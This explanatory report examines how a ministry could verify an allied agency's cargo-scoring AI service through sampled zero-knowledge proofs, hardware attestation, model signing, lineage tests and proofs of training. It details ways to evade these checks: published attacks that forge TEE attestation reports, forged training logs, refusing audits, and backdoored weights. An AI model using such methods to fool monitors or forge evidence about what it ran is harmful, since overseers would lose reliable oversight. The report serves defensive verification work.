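A provider could fully prove a few answers that an auditor picks, instead of proving part of every answer. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo and colleagues argue that a provider that cheats to save money has to cheat on many requests, so a modest random sample will include some of the bad ones. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching it, even with a check that detects only 1% of bad answers. That is a tiny share of the requests a large service handles, which may reach billions a day. Their prototype slowed the server by about 1%.

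Such audits can also catch overbilling. Some providers charge for reasoning tokens that customers cannot see and so cannot count. In Guo and colleagues' scheme, the proof for an audited answer must account for every billed token.

The argument assumes that the provider is rational, wants money, cheats on at least a tenth of its requests, and cannot tell an audit from an ordinary request. It does not cover a provider who would accept higher costs to deceive, or a bribed contractor who alters only a few scores a month, far fewer than a tenth.

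When most answers have no proof, cheating is profitable if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, which depends on how often the auditor samples. Suppose the ministry audits 1% of the scores, and every audit of a bad score exposes it. A provider that saves one cent per answer by using a cheaper model will lose money on average if the penalty is more than $1 per bad answer. But deterring a contractor who gets $50,000 for clearing one container would take a penalty of more than $5 million. Few contracts would allow that, and the ministry would find it even harder to impose a penalty on an allied government.

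A provider that knows it will fail an audit may also refuse to supply the proof, perhaps blaming a technical fault. Lim and Yong leave the penalty for refusal to whoever deploys the system. If refusal carries no penalty, a dishonest provider will refuse whenever it is selected for an audit it would fail, so the agreement should treat a proof as failed if it hasn't arrived by a reasonable deadline. That would be unfair if honest providers often failed to produce proofs. Song aims for at most one failure in about a million answers.

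Auditing a sample makes the most sense for services with an enormous number of requests. The ministry has only about 10,000 a week. If each fits in FlashProve's window and produces a one-token score, a single H100 could prove all of them in about 26 hours. Solberg estimates that a graphics processor costs about $2.50 an hour, and even at four times that price, the weekly bill would be about $260. The ministry would download 188 GB of proofs and could verify them in about two and a half hours by running 24 checks at a time. At that price, proving every request would make more sense than auditing a sample that gives a bribed contractor a 99% chance of escaping an audit.

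The calculation assumes that proving an output from the ally's model costs about as much as proving one from Maverick. Somebody would also have to adapt the prototype to the model and keep the texts short. But an overhead of 70 to 95 times is acceptable when answers are few and each one matters. Random audits are the better choice for a chatbot that drafts letters.

### What a valid proof leaves open

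A valid proof shows that an answer came from the committed integer model, which may differ from the model the provider advertises or serves. On two sets of ordinary text, FlashProve's integer version of Maverick chose a different top token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. For Lim and Yong's integer version of TinyLlama, the figure was about 15%. Many of these disagreements are probably between near-equal candidates, and Solberg's integer models lost little accuracy on standard tests. But the FlashProve team ran no such tests, so its figures do not measure how well the integer Maverick performs at any task.

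In one of Lim and Yong's early experiments, the integer version of TinyLlama kept too few digits of the running total that passes from layer to layer, and the model wrote nonsense. A valid proof would have certified that nonsense as the correct output of the committed model.

A provider could also serve the floating-point model and later prove that the integer version gives the same answer. Lim and Yong point out that such a proof is not evidence that the floating-point model ever ran. This may be acceptable to the ministry, since it would still know that the agreed integer model gives an 87 for that record. It would be a problem for anyone who wanted to know what the provider's server had done.

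The proof covers hidden prompts and other parts of the served system only if the verifier sees them or the provider commits to them. Song's design does not cover separate models that filter or summarise the output, unless the provider commits to those as well. *zkAgent* can show that a tool result came from the right source, but not that the source was correct. If the model looks up an exporter's record in a customs database and the record is wrong, the proof will still be valid.

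The proof also does not show that the answer is true. If a smuggler writes "ceramic tiles" on a manifest for a container of weapons, the model may correctly compute a score of 12 from that false description. The developer may also have trained the weights on bad data or planted a backdoor in them, and the proof would show only that those weights produced the score. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) explain in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a proof about private weights does not certify that the model is as large, or takes as much computation to run, as the provider advertises.

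Finally, a proof does not show where the computation took place. Song's statement covers whether the provider has a valid record of the computation, not which chip did the work. Every proof would still pass if the allied agency ran the model on a rented server in a third country, where the server's owner could read the ministry's shipping records.

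## Hardware attestation of the serving machine

A proof of inference doesn't show which machine did the work or who could read the input. Some processors offer evidence about both through a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area meant to shield code and data from whoever operates the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes this as a separation of roles in which a cloud company runs the chip, its maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code it loaded.

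If the allied agency served its cargo model from a TEE, it could keep its ordinary floating-point model, filters and random sampling, and the ministry would get evidence about all of them together. The agency's administrators could not read the shipping records, as long as the hardware works as its maker intends.

### One attested request

The chip identifies software by a measurement, which is a hash of what it loaded. A server starts in stages. Its firmware (built-in software) loads the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel loads the serving program. Each stage hashes the next one before running it and adds the result to a running value:

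m′ = H(m ‖ H(c))

Here m is the current value, c is the next component, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings. Software can change m only by adding another component. If the agency changes one line of a filter, every later value of m changes, and nobody knows a feasible way to choose further components that return m to the expected value.

The chipmaker fuses a secret key into each chip. That key certifies an attestation key, which a chain of certificates connects to the maker's published root certificate. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a signature without that chain shows only that some key signed the hash.

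The ministry's Monday batch could then go as follows:

1. The agency's server starts, and the chip records measurements of the code, the settings and the weights.
2. The ministry's program connects and sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The code in the TEE generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside. It asks the chip for a report that includes a hash of the nonce and the public key.
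4. The chip adds the measurement and its firmware versions, and signs the report with the attestation key.
5. The ministry follows the certificates to the maker's root. It checks the nonce, and compares the measurement and the firmware versions with the values it expects.
6. If everything matches, the ministry opens an encrypted channel to the public key in the report and sends the records. The scores come back through the same channel.

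Without the nonce, the agency could replay a report it saved before changing the model, and without the public key, it could show a genuine report from one machine while answering from another.

The encrypted session ends inside the TEE, so the ministry's contractor can delay or drop messages but cannot read or change them. The ministry needs only one attestation check for the whole batch because every score travels through the channel it opened after that check. If the ministry wants to keep evidence, the code in the TEE can also sign each score.

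The developer can run the same check to protect its weights. Gloria Z describes designs in which the developer releases the weights' decryption key only after verifying the TEE's report. The weights can then run on a server whose administrators never see them. That could make developers more willing to deposit a copy with an outside verifier who recomputes answers. Researchers have proposed TEEs for that purpose and for running evaluations.

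### Processors and graphics chips

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an early TEE, had little memory and ran only programs that developers had written for it. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so a provider can use ordinary serving software. The processor encrypts what it writes to the memory chips, so the hypervisor, the program that creates and manages virtual machines, can read only ciphertext there. The hypervisor still allocates the memory and can observe which parts a virtual machine uses and when.

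A large model does most of its arithmetic on graphics processors, whose memory lies outside that protection. Nvidia's H100 therefore has a confidential computing mode, with its own identity key and measured firmware. A program in the protected virtual machine fetches the H100's report, and the CPU and the H100 set up an encrypted link. The client can receive both chips' reports together. The largest models do not fit in a single TEE, so a provider that spreads one over eight graphics processors must attest all eight and encrypt the links between them.

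A TEE should slow a model far less than proving does, because the chips do the same arithmetic and add only encryption and checks. The extra time depends on how much data crosses between chips. A shipping record is a few kilobytes of text, and the weights may be hundreds of gigabytes, so on a single graphics processor most of the extra encryption happens once, when the server loads the model. A model spread over many chips has to exchange data for every token, so it may slow down more. Gloria Z expects some "privacy premium", since developers tuned most serving programs for speed. She also notes that researchers have tried TEE-based verification protocols on a small model inside a processor but not yet on the most advanced ones. Before signing an agreement, the ministry should have the provider time a typical Monday batch with the protected mode on and off.

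### Where the expected measurement comes from

The expected measurement, like the commitment in a proof, should not come from the agency alone. Otherwise, the agency could build a program with a hidden rule for one port and supply that program's measurement, and the ministry's check would pass every week.

Two builds of the same source code often differ slightly and therefore have different hashes, so publishing the source is not enough to let others check the measurement. In a reproducible build, the developer fixes every input, including the compiler and libraries, so anyone who builds the source gets an identical file and can compute its measurement. Few projects achieve this fully. A common substitute is a build service, such as GitHub Actions, that compiles the code and signs a statement linking the source to the result. The consumer then has to trust the build service as well.

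The ally may refuse to publish its filters and prompts. The institute that tested the model could then read the source, run the build and publish the measurement. The ministry would be relying on the institute's ability to review code, which is a different skill from testing models.

A transparency log protects against a version of the program built for one victim. It is a public list of releases that its keeper can extend but not rewrite. The keeper stores the entries in a Merkle tree, publishes the root, and can prove that each new root covers all the old entries. If the ministry accepts only measurements from the log, the agency can still release a program with a backdoor, but only in public, where other customers and reviewers may find it. Customers should also compare roots with one another, because a dishonest keeper could show each of them a different list.

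Apple built Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too heavy for a phone, around such a log. Every user's phone automatically checks that a server's software appears in the log before encrypting a request to it. The requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides who sent them. This makes it harder for an attacker inside Apple to steer one person's requests to a compromised server. Gloria Z calls this property non-targetability. Apple's users still depend on one company for the chips, the software and the servers. A relay would do little for the ministry, because a batch of 10,000 requests every Monday is easy to recognise even when nobody can read it.

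### What the measurement has to cover

Anything that could turn an 87 into a 20 belongs in the measurement:

- the weights, in the number format that the server uses
- hidden prompts, and the template that wraps each request
- filters on the input and the output
- tools, and the addresses they connect to
- sampling settings
- the routing code that decides which model receives a request
- start-up options, such as command-line arguments, environment variables and feature flags

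Start-up options are easy to overlook. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the design of WhatsApp's private AI service and, according to Gloria Z, heavily emphasized incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. If an unmeasured start-up flag can switch off a filter, an operator can use it without breaking any cryptography. Tinfoil addresses this by including a configuration file in the launch measurement. A small boot program runs first, enforces the file's requirements, fetches the reports of attached graphics processors and adds the results to what the chip signs.

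A genuine attestation can be worthless if the measured program sends its work to another machine. Suppose the program forwards each shipping record to a model on another server and returns that model's score. The code in the TEE is unaltered and the report is valid, but an unmeasured machine produced the score. Gloria Z gives a similar example of an assistant that runs in an Amazon TEE and sends all its prompts to Anthropic's API. Code reviewers have to find out which outside connections the program can open.

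A careless method of hashing the weights can also give two different models the same hash. A developer who wants to conceal the architecture might hash the weights as a sorted list, but then models with weights (3, 5) and (5, 3) would have the same hash. If the weight file is hashed too early, the server could also convert the weights to 4 bits after the check. The provider can address this by hashing the converted weights or by measuring the program that converts them.

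The measurement describes how the machine started, so the report stays the same if an intruder later takes over the kernel. Designers reduce this risk by putting almost nothing on the machine except the kernel and the serving program. There is no remote login or software installer, so an administrator has no ordinary way to change the system while it runs.

### How attestation has failed

Researchers have broken attestation on both Intel and AMD processors, and a dishonest provider could use some of their methods more easily than an outside intruder could.

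TEE.fail, an attack that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed in October 2025, uses a device costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers extracted secret keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including in some cases the attestation keys of fully updated machines. Someone who has an attestation key can sign a report with any measurement, without the chip. According to SecurityWeek, the attack also broke Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on a protected virtual machine on the processor. The attacker needs physical access to a server. Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), repeated its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), gave the same reason for planning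 no mitigation.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) described an attack using a small circuit board whose parts cost $159, excluding development and assembly. The encryption in these TEEs keeps data secret but does not show that the data are current, so the processor can mistake old contents for new. An attacker who controls the host's software needs one brief visit to the server to install the board. On Intel TDX, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, and it passed attestation.

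The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers read another customer's virtual machine only in TDX's default mode, but the forgery also worked in the optional mode with stronger integrity checks. The forgery is more serious for the ministry because a dishonest agency wants its own altered system to pass as the approved one, and doesn't need to break into anyone's virtual machine to do that.

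De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD about DDRop before publishing it. AMD had declined to mitigate an earlier physical attack that De Meulemeester helped report. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD stated that the attack fell outside the published threat model, the list of attackers a product is designed to resist.

*Mior* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich, describes a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, or forge valid attestation reports, without physical access to the server. The attack, made public in November 2026, requires control of the hypervisor and of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, along with a plug-in device such as a graphics card, according to The Hacker News in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). An organisation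 that serves a language model from its own machines has all of these. The memory attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on an EPYC 9135, the only chip the researchers tested, though they consider two older generations potentially affected.

AMD cannot rule Mior out of scope, as it did TEE.fail, because its threat model includes a hostile BIOS. AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send the platform update to server makers in December. Customers then have to get the update from their server's maker. Until the allied agency can show that it has installed the update, the ministry should give little weight to an attestation report from an affected chip.

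More fixes may be needed. Since October 2025, some of the same researchers have corrupted the same table of memory permissions in two other ways. One of these attacks, which Schlüter, Wech and Shinde describe in *FABRICKED*, also forged attestation reports, and AMD's fix for it did not stop Mior. Skyfall, published in the same week as Mior, leaks secrets from protected virtual machines, and its discoverers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. In August 2026, Intel (2026) also released firmware updates for high-severity flaws in the module that manages TDX's virtual machines. The ministry therefore has to check firmware versions as well as the measurement, and update its list of acceptable versions after each disclosure.

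An attacker can also target the connection to the machine rather than its chip. Attested TLS combines an attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. In July 2026, a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert such a connection to a compromised machine, so that the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to the compromised one. The team tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Affected products include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

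No chip maker can fix this alone, because the weakness is in the protocol. It checks which software a server runs but not where the server is, and many servers can run the same software. A working group of the IETF, the internet standards body, is adding formal verification (checking a protocol's design by mathematical proof) to its work on attested connections. A binding like the public key in step 3 is supposed to tie the report to one connection, but the ministry should ask for a proof that the exact protocol resists diversion.

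### Who can open the server

Intel and AMD reply to the physical attacks that they never designed these TEEs to stop someone who can open the server. This describes the products fairly, and the limits are published, but some who recommend TEEs don't mention them. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which TEE.fail and DDRop contradict. The makers also sometimes address flaws outside those limits. In December 2025, AMD released mitigations for the flaw described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though the flaw requires physical access and falls outside the threat model.

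The reply is most convincing when the contractor hosts the model on protected virtual machines rented from a large cloud company. The contractor has a motive to substitute a cheaper model but cannot enter the data centre, and the company's technicians have no reason to care how the model scores a container. To install a device, the contractor would have to bribe a technician, who would then have to find the right server and get past the locks and cameras.

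When the allied agency runs the servers in its own building, the organisation that the ministry wants to check also controls physical access to them. It can schedule the brief visit that DDRop requires as routine maintenance. Gloria Z judges that extracting keys in this way would be "relatively low-hanging fruit" for a state that wanted to evade a treaty. A state can also reach servers it doesn't own. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention legal compulsion and tampering during delivery, so a commercial data centre on the ally's territory offers limited protection against the ally.

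Even when the serving machine is in a rented cloud, an attacker may not have to enter the cloud company's building. If the ministry accepts a report from any genuine chip, a dishonest contractor can buy a server of the same type, extract its attestation key in a workshop, and sign reports for a protected machine that does not exist. To prevent this, the ministry could list the certified identities of chips in a data centre that its own inspectors have visited, and reject reports from all others.

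If those chips were moved to the ministry's building, the ministry would no longer have to worry about forged reports, but the developer would have to worry that the ministry might extract the weights. A site guarded by both governments would protect each of them better, provided that neither can enter the server room alone.

### What a chip and a proof each require you to trust

| | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
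|---|---|---|
| Ways to forge the evidence | Extract a chip's key, exploit its firmware, or get the maker to certify a false key | Break the cryptography or exploit a bug in the verifier |
| Physical security of the site | Essential | Irrelevant to whether the proof is sound |
| Value the consumer must get from someone it trusts | The expected measurement | The commitment to the weights |
| What it covers | All the measured software | The committed integer model, with the prompt and settings that the statement includes |
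| Consumer's data hidden from the provider | Yes, if the TEE holds | No |
| Extra work for the provider | Encryption and checks | 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, for FlashProve |
| Old evidence | Doubtful if the key may since have leaked | Still good while the cryptography holds |

The chip's maker is the hardest part of this to check. A person who can certify attestation keys at Intel, AMD or Nvidia could in principle produce valid reports for any measurement without having a chip. All three companies are American, so if the ally is the United States, asking for reports from two of them would not give the ministry a source outside the ally's jurisdiction. Gloria Z thinks relying only on makers based in one country would probably be unacceptable in a treaty. Outsiders can inspect the security chip designs published by projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, but it is much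 harder to confirm that a factory built a given chip to the published design.

Attestation and proofs have different weaknesses, so using both makes sense. Proofs for a random sample of answers would very probably expose an agency that forged its attestations to run a cheap model. An encrypted channel into a TEE stops a bribed contractor from altering a few scores, unless the contractor can obtain a chip's key. An agency that changes a few scores on its own servers could evade both checks, and only a proof for every score would rule that out.

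## Records of a model's origin and training

Proofs and attestation compare the served model with a reference value, but neither shows who trained the model or on what data. Suppose the ally tells the ministry that a named company trained the cargo model on ten years of inspection records. The ally could support that claim with provenance records, which are signed statements about where a model came from and how it changed.

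### Signing the model's files

A model is usually a folder containing the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, for signing the whole folder at once. The signing program hashes every file, lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to change the model.

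Someone who downloads the model can then check it:

1. Decide whose signature to accept.
2. Check the signature on the manifest with that signer's public key.
3. Hash the downloaded files.
4. Compare the results with the manifest, and reject the model if any hash differs.

The first step matters because an attacker can alter a model and sign it with their own key, which produces a valid signature.

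Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a program that implements the standard, can also sign without a permanent key. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account and receives a short-lived certificate, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Each signature goes into a public log, where developers can look for signatures they did not make. The program was still in alpha as of October 2025.

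NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. One example is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Checking the signature with NVIDIA's certificate shows users that NVIDIA published the files, but they still rely on NVIDIA to have copied Meta's release faithfully. The instructions tell users to download the certificate from the same service as the model. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a careful user would get the certificate by another route.

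OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and data, that signs each model automatically under the uploader's account. Anyone who took over that account could also produce valid signatures.

A valid signature shows that the files came from whoever controls a certain key or account and have not changed since they were signed. It does not show that the model is safe or accurate. An insider could have altered the weights before the company signed them. For that reason, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, suggests signing once when training ends and again at publication. It also advises consumers to check the files just before loading them, as well as after downloading them.

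The ministry cannot perform this check because it has no files to hash, but it could still benefit if the agency serves the model from an attested machine. The company would sign the hash of the weights, and the machine's report would include the hash of the weights it loaded. If the two hashes match and the attestation is genuine, the ministry knows that the model that produced the 87 is the one the company signed.

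### Build records and bills of materials

A signer can vouch for more than a list of hashes. For example, a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI describes claims that a certain process produced the model from certain inputs, or that the model got a certain score on a test. Each claim in the guide ends with the words "as attested by identity A".

Several formats can record claims about a model's origin and training. in-toto is a general format for signed statements about a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses it to record how a build produced a file. A bill of materials lists the parts of a product, and the two main formats for software, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models.

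| Format | What it describes | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF model signing | The finished files | File names, hashes |
| in-toto | Any claim about a file | The file's hash, the type of claim, the claim |
| SLSA provenance | How a build produced a file | Who ran the build, its settings, its inputs, start and end times |
| SPDX (AI profile) | A model and what went into it | Type of model, training information, datasets, test results, limitations, energy use |
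| CycloneDX | A model and what went into it | Task, architecture, datasets, test results, intended uses, limitations, parent models |

Most suppliers of models publish far less than this. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the entries for 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% name a base model and only 7.1% name any training dataset. Those entries are tags that the uploader fills in, usually without signing them.

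Even a signed and complete bill of materials relies mostly on the supplier's word. An independent build service can sign the record for a compiled program, but a large training run usually takes place on machines the developer controls, so the developer signs its own record. If the developer lists ten years of inspection records but trained on only six, its signature will still be valid.

The signature makes the company answerable for the claim, because the company cannot easily deny having made it. The Coalition for Secure AI relies on this and expects consumers who discover a false claim to trust that signer less in future. But the ministry must first discover that the claim is false, even where the law requires the company to document its data.

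### Records for a single answer

Records of the model's origin say nothing about how one answer reached the ministry. AEX, the signing proposal described earlier, covers that journey. Suppose the contractor converts the ministry's records to the agency's format, and then converts the scores back. With AEX, the parties sign as follows:

1. The ministry sends its request with a random number and marks a signed reply as required.
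2. The contractor signs a receipt that links the hash of the ministry's request to the hash of the converted one.
3. The agency signs the hash of the converted request together with the hash of the scores it returns.
4. The contractor signs another receipt, which links the hash of the agency's scores to the hash of the converted scores, and signs the complete record.

The ministry checks the signatures and its own hashes as before, and also checks that each receipt starts from the hash where the previous one ended. If a reply arrives in pieces, each piece updates a running hash, so a missing or reordered piece changes the final value. In Guan's prototype, checking a reply took 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds.

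The ministry sees only hashes of the text between the two conversions. If the contractor changes the 87 to a 20 and signs a receipt labelled "format conversion", every check will pass. Guan acknowledges that a receipt does not show that a change was reasonable. The ministry could accept only replies that nobody has altered since the agency signed them, and convert the scores itself.

Other gaps depend on how the ministry uses AEX. The ministry can leave some fields of a request out of the hash, such as tracking numbers that a router has to add, but the contractor can then change those fields undetected. The contractor could also remove the signed record, so the ministry has to reject unsigned replies. And if the model's answers vary from run to run, the contractor could send the same request ten times and pass on the signed score it likes best. To prevent this, the agency would have to refuse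 any request whose random number it has already seen.

### Tests of descent

Even without the supplier's records, an outsider can test whether a model descends from another one. Suppose the company says it trained the cargo model from scratch but actually fine-tuned a free open-weight model. Smugglers could then download the parent model and practise on it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that attack prompts developed on a base model work better against its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed on unrelated models.

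Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare the next token that two models choose after the same random prompts. With T prompts, the similarity between the suspected parent f and the tested model g is

μ = (1/T) Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

where xⱼ is the j-th prompt and 1[ ] equals 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the tester computes the same share for control models that cannot be the parent. A standard test for comparing two proportions then shows whether the suspected parent agrees with the tested model significantly more than every control does.

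Suppose, on 1,000 prompts, the cargo model agrees with the suspected parent 450 times and with the closest control 300 times. The gap is about seven standard errors, far more than chance would explain. If the counts were 320 and 300, the gap would be about one standard error, and the tester could not conclude anything.

With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the test's positive results were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true descendants. The models had at most 4 billion parameters. With more prompts, the test found more descendants but also produced more false positives, because with enough data even a slight resemblance between unrelated models becomes statistically significant.

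The test's accuracy depends heavily on the controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls on a varied set of models, fewer than 10% of the positive verdicts were right. If the ministry used ordinary chatbots as controls to test whether its ally had copied another country's cargo model, the two cargo models would probably look related simply because both specialize in shipping.

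A newer test checks whether two models share unusual mistakes. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keep 40 for which the parent model chooses the same wrong answer with high confidence in nearly every ordering of the options. An unrelated model must also rarely choose that answer. The tester then asks the suspected descendant each question in four orderings and counts how many of the 160 answers match the parent's. In one example with Qwen models, a fine-tuned descendant agreed with its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model agreed on 10.

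On 770 pairs of models, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. Four older tests, including Nikolić and colleagues' test and LLMmap, found between 7% and 19%. Much of that gap came from the prompt format. Many fine-tuned models use a chat template that their parent models don't, and the older tests are sensitive to the difference. When every model received plain prompts, the best older test found 81.6% of the related pairs and Stemma found 89.8%.

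False alarms add up across comparisons, as they do across repeated weekly tests. If the ministry compared the cargo model with 50 unrelated open models at a 1% false-positive rate, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one false match. It would also need an endpoint that answers general questions, not one that accepts only shipping records. Zhang, Safronov and Martin did not test Stemma against a supplier who tries to evade it. They drew their questions from a public set, so such a supplier could retrain the model on them. They advise against accusing anyone on the basis of a Stemma score alone.

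A test that uses the order of the training data avoids the problem of choosing controls. Language models remember recent training examples slightly better than older ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures the likelihood the tested model assigns to each of the parent's training passages, then computes the rank correlation between those likelihoods and the order in which the parent trained on the passages. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model can show a correlation only by chance, even if it trained on the same passages, so the p-value is exact.

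The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but the test can detect them with enough passages. Of more than 40 fine-tuned models tested, all but six gave a p-value of at most about one in 100 million. The test also works through an API that returns only text. Its main drawback is that the tester needs the parent model's training data in the order it was used, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of just one part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

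The same test turned up an error in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that researchers often use to study training. According to the documentation, the developers removed duplicate texts from the training data, but the test strongly suggests that the model was trained on the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). The developers had published their data and had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, so provenance records can be wrong even when the people who write them are honest.

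Someone who holds the weights can compare them directly. *modelDNA* (2026) made no mistakes on a set of models that its developers generated, though real models are harder. An institute with a copy of the cargo model could run such a test for the ministry, but it should first decide what counts as descent. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) treats a model distilled from another as unrelated because it inherits no weights, whereas Stemma treats it as related. The broader definition is more useful to the ministry because a distilled model may share its teacher's weaknesses.

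The institute may also want to know whether this month's update descends from the version it tested or only belongs to the same family. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) found that an earlier lineage test often misidentified models from the same family as parent and child.

### Logs of a training run

Tests of descent do not show what a developer did during training. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed *Proof-of-Learning*, in which the developer keeps a log that someone else can check by repeating parts of the run. The log contains the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints, along with the settings and the data used between them. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one, and accepts the log if

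‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ

Here W is the checkpoint in the log, W′ is the verifier's result, and δ is a tolerance for the small numerical differences between honest runs. To save work, the verifier repeats only the stretches of training where the weights changed most. Jia and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, the largest with about 25 million parameters, and argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as training the model.

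Other researchers soon found forgeries that took less computation. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) described how someone with a stolen model could fabricate earlier checkpoints and then adjust the training images until each step led from one checkpoint to the next. In *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Congyu Fang and colleagues, including several of proof-of-learning's inventors, found that changing the verifier's settings defeated many of these forgeries. But they also found others that took less computation and were harder to stop.

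One of the attacks exploits the tolerance, δ. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the forger places the invented checkpoints 0.001 apart, with a learning rate so low that training barely moves the weights. The verifier's retrained weights will be within 0.01 of the next checkpoint whatever the data were. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version of the scheme without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

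*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, 2023) responded to the forgeries by introducing proof-of-training-data, in which the developer hands over the full training data, the code and the checkpoints. The developer must also fix the random seed in advance. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so the developer can't choose these later to fit a forged log.

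The verifier then looks for signs that the model learned from the data in the log. Just after a model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage unusually well, and the effect fades as training continues. If the log lists a batch of inspection records between the fourth and fifth checkpoints, the fifth should predict those records noticeably better than the fourth. If it doesn't, the developer probably used other data. This check takes much less computing than repeating the training, and the verifier can still repeat a few suspicious stretches.

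These checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning that the researchers knew of. Their main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A developer could probably still hide a short stretch of training on undeclared data, since the declared data would show all the expected signs. The verifier also sees the weights and all the data, so the method suits a trusted institute better than the ministry.

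### Proving a training run in zero knowledge

With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer would publish commitments to the data, the starting weights and the final weights. It would then prove that the agreed training procedure produces the final weights from the data and starting weights, without having to show anyone the data or any of the weights.

Each training step involves more work than producing an answer. If a layer multiplies its input X by its weights W to get Y, training also has to compute how the error changes with the weights and with the input:

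∂L/∂W = Xᵀ · ∂L/∂Y

∂L/∂X = ∂L/∂Y · Wᵀ

L is the error, and the superscript T means that the matrix's rows and columns are swapped. Sumcheck can verify these products too, but each layer now has three of them instead of one. The developer must also prove the update to the weights, and a large run repeats all this over very many steps.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reviews the systems built so far for proving training. zkDL proves training for image models with tens of millions of parameters. VeriLoRA works with language models of up to 13 billion parameters, but only for LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds to prove a single step, so proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 29 days.

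Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design for the initial training of the largest models, known as pre-training, which would prove only a sample of the steps:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the architecture, the data and the starting weights.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of six intermediate results from every layer at every step.
3. An auditor's device on the network hashes the traffic between the machines.
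4. The auditor picks a step. The developer reruns it from saved weights and proves that the results match the published hashes and the traffic, and that a random sample of the operations is correct.

The auditor's device is there to stop a developer from publishing a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. The design keeps ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the developer does not have to train an integer version of the model. But every rerun must match the original exactly, which requires the chips to add numbers in a fixed order.

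The researchers estimate that these changes would add $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which would otherwise cost about $100 million. Most of the increase would come from fixing the order of operations. The proofs would add a further cost. Storing the weights takes about 810 gigabytes per step, so the researchers suggest keeping only the last 100 steps. To check an older step, an auditor would need the developer to repeat the training from an earlier saved point.

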